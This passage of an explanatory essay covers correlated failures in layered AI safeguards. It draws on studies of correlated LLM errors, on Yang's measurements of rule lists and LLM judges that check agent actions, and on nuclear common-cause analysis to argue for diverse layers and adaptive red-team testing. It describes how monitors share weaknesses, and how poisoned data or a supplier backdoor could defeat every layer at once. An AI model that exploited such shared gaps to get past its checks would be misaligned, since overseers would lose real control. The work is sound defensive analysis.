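0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attacks. Each layer also misses another 9% for its own reasons, so the combined rate is about

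0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or 1.1%.

Three layers that share a weakness can together miss 1.07% of attacks, about eleven times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently, even though each layer still misses 10% when tested alone. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to 1.01%. Halving the shared part of the misses would reduce it to 0.59%, so removing a common cause can help more than adding another safeguard.

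*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares fully independent with perfectly correlated failures in safeguards against AI that behaves harmfully without any attacker. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, they would fail 10% of the time, and a single safeguard that failed 1% of the time would be ten times safer.

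Attackers can also try more than once. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At 1.07% per try, it takes 93 tries to reach the same chance. An alarm that stopped the attacker after ten tries would cut the chance to about 1% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher. Real tries are rarely independent, because a fixed filter returns the same result for the same file every time, and an attacker who finds the shared weakness can keep using it.

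### What makes layers fail together?

| What the layers share | How one event can defeat them all | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples mislead every model trained on them | Data from another source, or a rule that nobody trained |
| Supplier | One backdoor or faulty update arrives in every product | A different supplier with a different base model |
| Operator | A tired or deceived person approves bad advice and dismisses the alarm | A second person with separate information, or an automatic limit |
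| Network | One intrusion or outage alters or cuts off several safeguards | A device that relies on its own measurements |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the danger of using a single family of models to write, defend and test software. If the models tend to overlook a flaw when writing the code, they also tend to overlook it when testing.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends building redundant components for cars with different models, training data and development teams. These differences help, but layers that differ in all three ways may still fail on the same cases because some cases are hard for any model.

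### How often do AI systems make the same mistake?

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. They ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

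Many programs contained the same geometry error. They drew the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, and these are not always the same. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Voting worked well against errors that only one program made, including those of a program that had failed 10,469 times. It could not remove errors that two of the three programs shared, and about a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each.

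Other measurements of the benefit vary widely. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The benefit was larger in older experiments, where using two different programs instead of one made failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

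Language models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

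Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that bought both so that one could check the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

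A larger panel of models doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one was right.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before it takes them, as a utility or hospital might do. One was a list of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and two of the judges missed 10.5% each.

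| Pair of safeguards | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were less accurate than a second judge, but adding them to the first judge helped much more. Yang found no clear advantage in choosing judges from different companies. Improving one layer's own score didn't necessarily improve the combined defence either. An extra set of rules cut the rule list's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

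A layer that works differently from the others must still be effective. The rules missed 53% of actions from technical areas they were not written for. Yang also detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but this does not prove that they are independent. Defences tested on fixed attacks, as these were, often do much worse against adaptive attackers.

### What nuclear and aviation safety can add

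Nuclear engineers have long tried to put numbers on common-cause failure. One standard method uses alpha factors, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, calculate from records of equipment failures at US plants. For a group of m similar components,

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. For pairs of one type of pump, α₂ is 1.07%, so about 11 in every 1,000 failure events disabled both pumps.

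The same ratio is 33% for Yang's two AI judges. Each missed 59 actions and both missed the same 29, so 29 of the 89 actions that got past at least one judge got past both. If the judges had been independent, the ratio would have been about 6%. This suggests that two AI judges can share a far larger proportion of their failures than two pumps do, although the comparison is loose because Yang's figures come from chosen test cases and the pump figures from years of service.

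Ma and colleagues can use this method because plants have recorded their failures for decades. But recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, which leaves little data for new estimates. No comparable record exists for layers that protect AI, and even if one did, attackers would make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a different approach to digital equipment, and it suits AI better. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains that only fairly simple digital systems can be tested fully. Backup systems may fail together, in what is called a common-cause failure, if they share a design, run copies of the same software or depend on each other in ways nobody has noticed. Traditional analysis can't predict how likely this is. Under NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving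 Digital I&C Systems*, applicants must therefore analyse each possible common-cause failure in a depth that matches the risk.

A hospital could do the same by assuming that its main AI supplier's model is compromised everywhere it runs, including in the filter that checks the answers, and then listing the safeguards that remain. A utility that did this would still have its relays. The exercise doesn't require estimating how likely the attack is, but it finds only the dependencies that people think to look for. The NRC also cautions that one published method for scoring how diverse a system is has not been benchmarked.

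Aviation safety uses the Swiss cheese model, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Older, hidden failures usually contribute to the immediate error. For example, if a grid operator approves a dangerous switching action, the hidden failure might be a staff shortage that also left alarms unread and meters unchecked.

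The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates the model with infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together prevent many. It adds that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the approach focuses on preventing accidents, and an attacker can look for an existing gap that runs through every layer.

### The cost of extra layers

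Adding detectors reduces missed attacks but usually increases false alarms. Suppose three independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of clean cases, and any one of them can alert the staff. The chance of a false alert in each clean case is then 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. In 10,000 clean cases, that makes about 297 false alerts, compared with 100 from a single detector. The table shows how the result changes if staff receive an alert only when several detectors agree.

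| Rule for alerting staff | Attacks missed | False alerts in 10,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 100 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 297 |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 3 |
| All three | 27.1% | Almost none |

The same choice arises when a drone combines several sensors. If attacks are rare, the two-out-of-three rule may be the best of these rules. For example, if those 10,000 clean cases came with ten attacks, the any-one rule would catch about one more attack than a single detector but produce 197 more false alerts. At ten minutes per alert, staff would spend almost 50 hours on false alerts, compared with 17 for a single detector.

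People who see hundreds of false alarms start to dismiss alerts, which is known as alarm fatigue. Staff who carefully check every alert from one detector will miss 10% of attacks. Staff with three detectors will miss more than 10% if they dismiss more than about one real alert in ten, and the extra detectors will then have made the hospital or utility less safe.

New layers also make a system more complicated. The NRC points out that digital upgrades can connect functions that used to run on separate equipment, which creates new ways for them to fail together. It also checks that security features added to a nuclear safety system don't make that system less reliable.

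False confidence is harder to measure. A utility that believes its layers miss 0.1% of attacks might let a model operate equipment that staff would otherwise operate. If the true rate is 1.1%, the utility has accepted eleven times the risk it intended. Dung and Mai argue that developers should proceed more cautiously when their safeguards are likely to fail together.

### One strong model, a simple model or no AI

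An alternative to layers is to put the effort into one provably robust model. A mathematical guarantee covers every alteration within its stated limits, including those nobody has thought of yet. A single model that missed only 1% of attacks would also do slightly better than the three partly linked layers above, and would have only one set of false alarms.

Existing guarantees cover only small changes to an input, and an invented guideline in a patient's record or a dummy tank is a large one. A guarantee about the model also doesn't protect against an intruder who alters its answer afterwards. Dung and Mai add that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow, and that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use. A guarantee is a good layer of defence, but the other layers are still necessary.

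The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) advise using technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail (*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024). In medicine, Abtahi and colleagues conclude that patient safety may require a move from opaque, high-performing models to more interpretable ones with built-in constraints. An engineer can read a short list of rules and see that one is missing, but nobody can check a large language model this way.

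But a simple model may not be able to do the job. A short list of rules can't read an X-ray, and Yang's rules missed 53% of unfamiliar harmful actions, which shows how badly simple methods can do outside the area they were written for. Attackers can also read simple rules. The regulators suggest deploying simple technology alongside AI to keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm, which is a form of layering.

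The third alternative is to keep AI out of the most critical functions, so that attackers have no model there to poison or deceive. The three regulators accept that AI may sometimes be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so serious. The argument for leaving AI out is most convincing when an older method, such as a protective relay, already works well.

Leaving AI out has its own risks, because people and conventional software also make mistakes. The regulators give the example of workers who handle radioactive material through gloves in a sealed box. An AI system could do the work and spare them radiation, and this benefit could outweigh a negligible risk of damaging the box. Keeping AI out of a critical function also doesn't always protect it. In another of the regulators' examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine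 then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra strain on its safety systems, which contain no AI.

These alternatives work better as parts of a layered system than as replacements for it. If a mistake would be irreversible and a proven conventional method exists, an organisation has little reason to add AI. In other cases, a simple check that works differently from the model is likely to protect more than a second model of the same kind. An organisation can make either choice without knowing the exact miss rates.

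### What would a convincing test measure?

Testers should run the same attacks against the whole system and record which layers miss each one. If the layers fail independently, the whole system's miss rate should equal the product of their separate miss rates. A higher measured rate shows that the layers tend to fail together. Repeating the test with one layer removed shows how much protection that layer adds. If removing it makes no difference, the organisation could spend the money elsewhere.

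An adaptive red team should carry out the attacks. It should report its chance of success over a whole series of tries, and how many tries it made before someone stopped it. The testers should also switch off or take over anything that several layers share, such as a supplier's model or a network, to see what still works.

Showing that a defence has a very low miss rate requires a large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get through, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success. In one of Yang's sets of cases, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and a judge, but at the same confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Even 3,000 failed attempts would be little evidence that the defences can stop a new kind of attack.

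The staff who will handle the alerts should take part in the test, with their normal workload and a realistic number of false alarms. Otherwise, the test may count harmful actions as caught when nobody would have acted on the alert. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if asking for human review counted as catching them, and 9.8% if it did not. The right figure depends on whether someone responds and makes the right decision.

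Timing should continue until staff have contained the attack, as Thapa and colleagues propose for infrastructure. Their other criteria are how well staff can understand the AI's output, how well the system resists attack, how secure its suppliers are and how the organisation responds to an incident.

Organisations would have to repeat the test after major changes, and some changes are easy to miss. When Yang requested answers from one model, a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches. A test result applies only to the versions tested, so testers need to record which versions they used.

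Testers should also run the same attacks against the simplest workable alternative, such as fixed rules or trained staff without AI. If a layered AI system forecasts demand better on ordinary days but fails more often under attack, the utility can then decide whether the better forecasts are worth the extra risk.
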